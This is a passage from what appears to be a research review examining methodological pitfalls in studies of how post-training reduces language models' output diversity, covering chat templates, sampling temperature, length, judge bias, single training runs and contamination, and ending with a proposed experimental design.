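A tuned model that gets a bare instruction may also fail to follow it, and text that strays from the instruction looks varied. One can examine this with two models that Yun and colleagues trained from the Llama 3.2 3B base model on the same instruction data, one with the chat template and one without. The first three rows give embedding distances, and the last two give accuracy.

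| Task | Template in training and prompt | Template in training only | Template in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPrompts | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| ROCStory | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Story Cloze | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| GSM8K | 39% | 24% | 44% |
| IFEval | 31% | 16% | 31% |

In the middle column, the prompt does not match the training, and accuracy on arithmetic and instruction following falls below even the base model's (26% and 18%). The last column removes the mismatch. Yun and colleagues conclude that the model without a template is about as varied as the one in the middle column. That is roughly true for WritingPrompts, but on the two sets of short stories less than a third of the gain in variety remains. Much of the gain on those tasks may therefore have come from the mismatch.

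Yun and colleagues did not measure a base model's diversity, so one can only estimate how much of the gap between base and tuned models comes from the template. On WritingPrompts, adding the template lowered the average distance of the five tuned models by about a fifth. If it had the same effect on Olmo 3 Think, removing it would raise that model's distance from 0.20 to about 0.25, still less than half of the base model's 0.54. The template alone probably cannot explain the loss of variety in stories, but it could explain much of a smaller difference.

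Whether to remove the template's effect depends on the research question. People who chat with an assistant always get the template, so for them its effect is part of the product. A researcher who wants to know what training did to the weights needs to test both models in both formats. Otherwise the comparison will usually overstate the effect of training. Li and colleagues partly controlled for format by giving the base model the same instruction as plain text, which removed most of the apparent change in style between base and SFT on *The New Yorker*. In surveys, the order of the answer options can also affect the two models differently.

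### The same temperature

Most of the studies in the table sample both models at the same temperature, but a low temperature removes more variety from a model whose probabilities are already concentrated. Suppose a base model gives two possible next words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and its tuned version gives them 90% and 10%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the effective number of choices more for the tuned model.

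| Setting | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60/40 (1.96) | 90/10 (1.38) |
| Temperature 0.6 | 66/34 (1.90) | 97.5/2.5 (1.12) |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 66/34 (1.90) | 100/0 (1.00) |

At temperature 1, the tuned model picks the second word one time in ten. At temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, the settings Karouzos and colleagues used, it never picks that word, while the base model's choices hardly change. Sampling both models at the same low temperature can therefore exaggerate the effect of tuning.

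When Karouzos and colleagues reran the base model at its recommended settings, its embedding distance averaged 0.368, compared with 0.323 in the main experiment. They concluded that the temperature difference was too small to explain the gap, but they did not rerun the tuned models, for which the example suggests temperature matters more. The rerun also used a stricter top-p cutoff, so it did not isolate the effect of temperature. On CNN/DailyMail, the base model was less varied in the rerun despite the higher temperature (0.254 against 0.279), presumably because the cutoff removed more variety than the temperature added.

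High temperatures can bias the comparison too. Suppose a base model gives two sensible words probabilities of 57% and 38%, and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over 1,000 poor ones. At temperature 1.2, which Li and colleagues used, the poor words' share rises to about 20% before any top-p cutoff. A tuned model that gave the poor words almost no probability would be much less affected. The base model would then seem more varied partly because it wrote worse text.

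No single temperature solves both problems. It is better to run each model at several temperatures and compare how varied the outputs are at a given level of quality. Prompt format also matters, since Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased variety less when the prompt used the model's chat template.

### Length and repetition

N-gram measures can exaggerate the loss of variety from tuning because tuned models write longer answers, and can hide it because base models repeat themselves within an answer.

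Karouzos and colleagues tested for an effect of length by comparing tasks. GSM8K and TruthfulQA answers were about equally long (137 and 142 words), but their average embedding distances were 0.128 and 0.262. They concluded from such comparisons that length does not explain the differences in diversity. However, these figures are averages over all 13 models. If the base model wrote 100 words on every task and the tuned model wrote 500, every task would have the same average length, and length could still account for the difference between the models. A proper check would compare answers of similar length to the same prompts.

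Li and colleagues did more to control for length. For measures that depend on length, they fitted a straight line relating the score to the number of sentences, then compared how far scores fell above or below the line. A straight line cannot fully correct the scores of very short texts. They also repeated the style analysis with a fixed number of sentences per text and still found a fall in variation.

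### Embeddings, classifiers and judges

An embedding model may miss a difference that matters to readers. Karouzos and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default reads only the first 384 tokens of a text, while the stories averaged about 700 words. If they kept the default, two stories that begin alike and end differently would look more similar than they are. This would exaggerate the narrowing if tuned models vary their endings more than their openings.

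Li and colleagues also measured variation without embeddings, using simple features such as the rate of commas, the length of words and the amount of dialogue. Six of the seven features varied less from story to story in the final model's text than in people's. Overall variation was 73% of the human level, compared with 52% with style embeddings. The finding that the model's stories vary less therefore does not depend on the embedding model, though the size of the difference does.

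Developers often build classifiers and judge models from tuned models, which raises another problem. Li and colleagues trained their emotion classifier on labels from GPT-5.5. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, agreement between the labels and human annotations was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues then simulated the classifier's errors and found that a true gap of about 20 percentage points between human and model text would appear as a gap of about 10. They argue that the errors can hide a difference but cannot create one. This is true only if the classifier errs at the same rates on both kinds of text, and it was not tested on any of the models' continuations. Suppose 40% of the sentences in both human stories and a model's more restrained prose were angry. If the classifier missed 30% of the angry sentences in the human stories and 50% of those in the model's prose,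 it would report 28% anger for the humans and 20% for the model.

Judge models probably favour text from tuned models. Karouzos and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini each pair of stories in both orders, which cancels any preference for the story shown first but not for the style of tuned models. Karouzos and colleagues treat these ratings as supplementary. If the judge does favour that style, its ratings will overstate how much quality tuning adds in return for the lost variety.

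### Training methods and data together

A released base model and its tuned version differ in everything the developer did after pretraining, so comparing them cannot show whether a difference in their outputs came from the example answers, the preference data, the training method or the number of updates. For commercial models, outsiders may not know which methods the developer used, as the mislabelling of text-davinci-002 showed.

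Comparing training stages narrows down the possible causes of a loss of diversity, but it cannot separate the effect of a stage's method from that of its data. Even the Think and Instruct lines, which share a sequence of methods, differ in both their SFT data and the model that SFT started from. In their results, Karouzos and colleagues say only that the stage at which diversity falls varies with the data. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the data determine the loss, which a comparison of these two lines cannot establish.

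Fortier and colleagues could attribute a change in their model's answers to a few added metaphors because they kept everything else the same, but their training set had about a thousand examples instead of millions.

### One training run

Two runs of the same training recipe can produce different models because the sampled answers and the order of the examples differ. Most of the studies in the table test only one checkpoint per recipe, so they cannot estimate this variation.

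Among the RL-Zero models, the one trained on instruction-following rewards kept on average 99% of the base model's embedding distance and the one trained on code kept 88%, with mathematics in between. Karouzos and colleagues infer that more specific rewards narrow a model more. But the average Vendi score over the 15 tasks is 3.2 for the code model and 3.1 for the model trained on a general mixture, the opposite of the order their inference predicts. A longer run on code scored 3.3, so training length affected the score about as much as some differences in reward did.

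A narrow confidence interval does not show how much a result would vary if the model were trained again. Li and colleagues estimate that the final model's topic-shift score is 0.0228 below the human one, with a 95% interval from 0.0222 to 0.0234. The interval is narrow because they measured thousands of continuations, but all of them came from one trained model. Another run of the same training could produce a difference well outside that interval.

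The same problem affects counts of comparisons. Outside the Olmo family, surprise and conflict became less frequent in all nine combinations of model and story collection, but the nine combinations came from only three pairs of models. If each pair were equally likely to move in either direction, all three would move down one time in eight. Agreement between research groups is weaker evidence than it seems when they test the same few releases. Much of the evidence on training stages comes from Olmo and Tülu models, which share a developer.

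### Base models that have read assistants' text

Recent base models may have trained on other models' output, so Milička and colleagues included the older davinci-002, which they regard as uncontaminated. The Olmo 3 base model certainly saw assistant-like text during midtraining.

It is unknown how much of the effect of tuning this hides. Running the same diversity tests on Olmo 3 before and after midtraining could provide an estimate, although the mathematics and code added at that stage could also change the result.

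Test questions can also leak into the post-training data. Karouzos and colleagues searched those data for runs of 13 consecutive tokens from their tests. In Instruct's SFT data, they found matches for 30% of the HumanEval text and 26% of the WildBench text. In Think's, they found matches for slightly over 20% of each. A model that has seen a question with its answer may repeat that answer, which would make tuning appear to narrow the model more than it does on new questions. But the overlap was 0.0% for WritingPrompts, PRISM and TruthfulQA, and the tuned models lost much of their variety on those tests too.

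### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, because the developers of the most capable systems seldom release their base models. One exception is the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 pair that Milička and colleagues tested. Yun and colleagues found that the chat template reduced variety at every size of Qwen3 they tried, but that result shows an effect of the prompt rather than of training.

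Extrapolating these results to commercial assistants is risky, even if the models are otherwise similar. A deployed assistant usually receives a system prompt, a long set of instructions from its developer, before the user's first message, and most of these experiments omit it. Milička and colleagues tried to reproduce this by generating one set of texts with a leaked ChatGPT system prompt. The tests also mostly use short English texts and single requests. Li and colleagues note that their results might not apply to novels, screenplays, genre fiction or writing in other languages, and that longer or freer tasks could show larger effects.

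### The minimum design for a causal claim

To test whether DPO on a particular set of preference pairs makes a model's outputs less varied, a researcher could start from one base model with known pretraining data, train eight SFT models from it that differ only in random seed, and randomly assign four to each of two groups. One group would get DPO on the real pairs, and the other would get DPO on the same pairs with the "preferred" and "rejected" labels assigned by coin toss. Both groups would see the same texts for the same number of updates, so the main difference between them would be whether the labels carried information about preference.

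A simple ranking test needs at least four models per group to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. With three per group, there are 20 ways to divide the six models. In two of them, every model in one group is more varied than every model in the other, so a split this clean would happen by chance 10% of the time. With four per group, there are 70 ways, and the chance falls to about 3%.

Each model, including the base model, would answer the same few hundred prompts, both as plain text and in the chat template, at several temperatures. The researcher would measure variety among all outputs, and again among only those that human readers judged acceptable without knowing their source. The analysis would treat each trained model as one observation, however many stories it wrote.

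Testing the effect of SFT data requires the same design one stage earlier, with two sets of example answers to the same prompts, one from a single teacher and the other from many teachers. Either result would apply only to the base model and data tested, so a general claim about DPO or SFT would need the same result from other base models and data.
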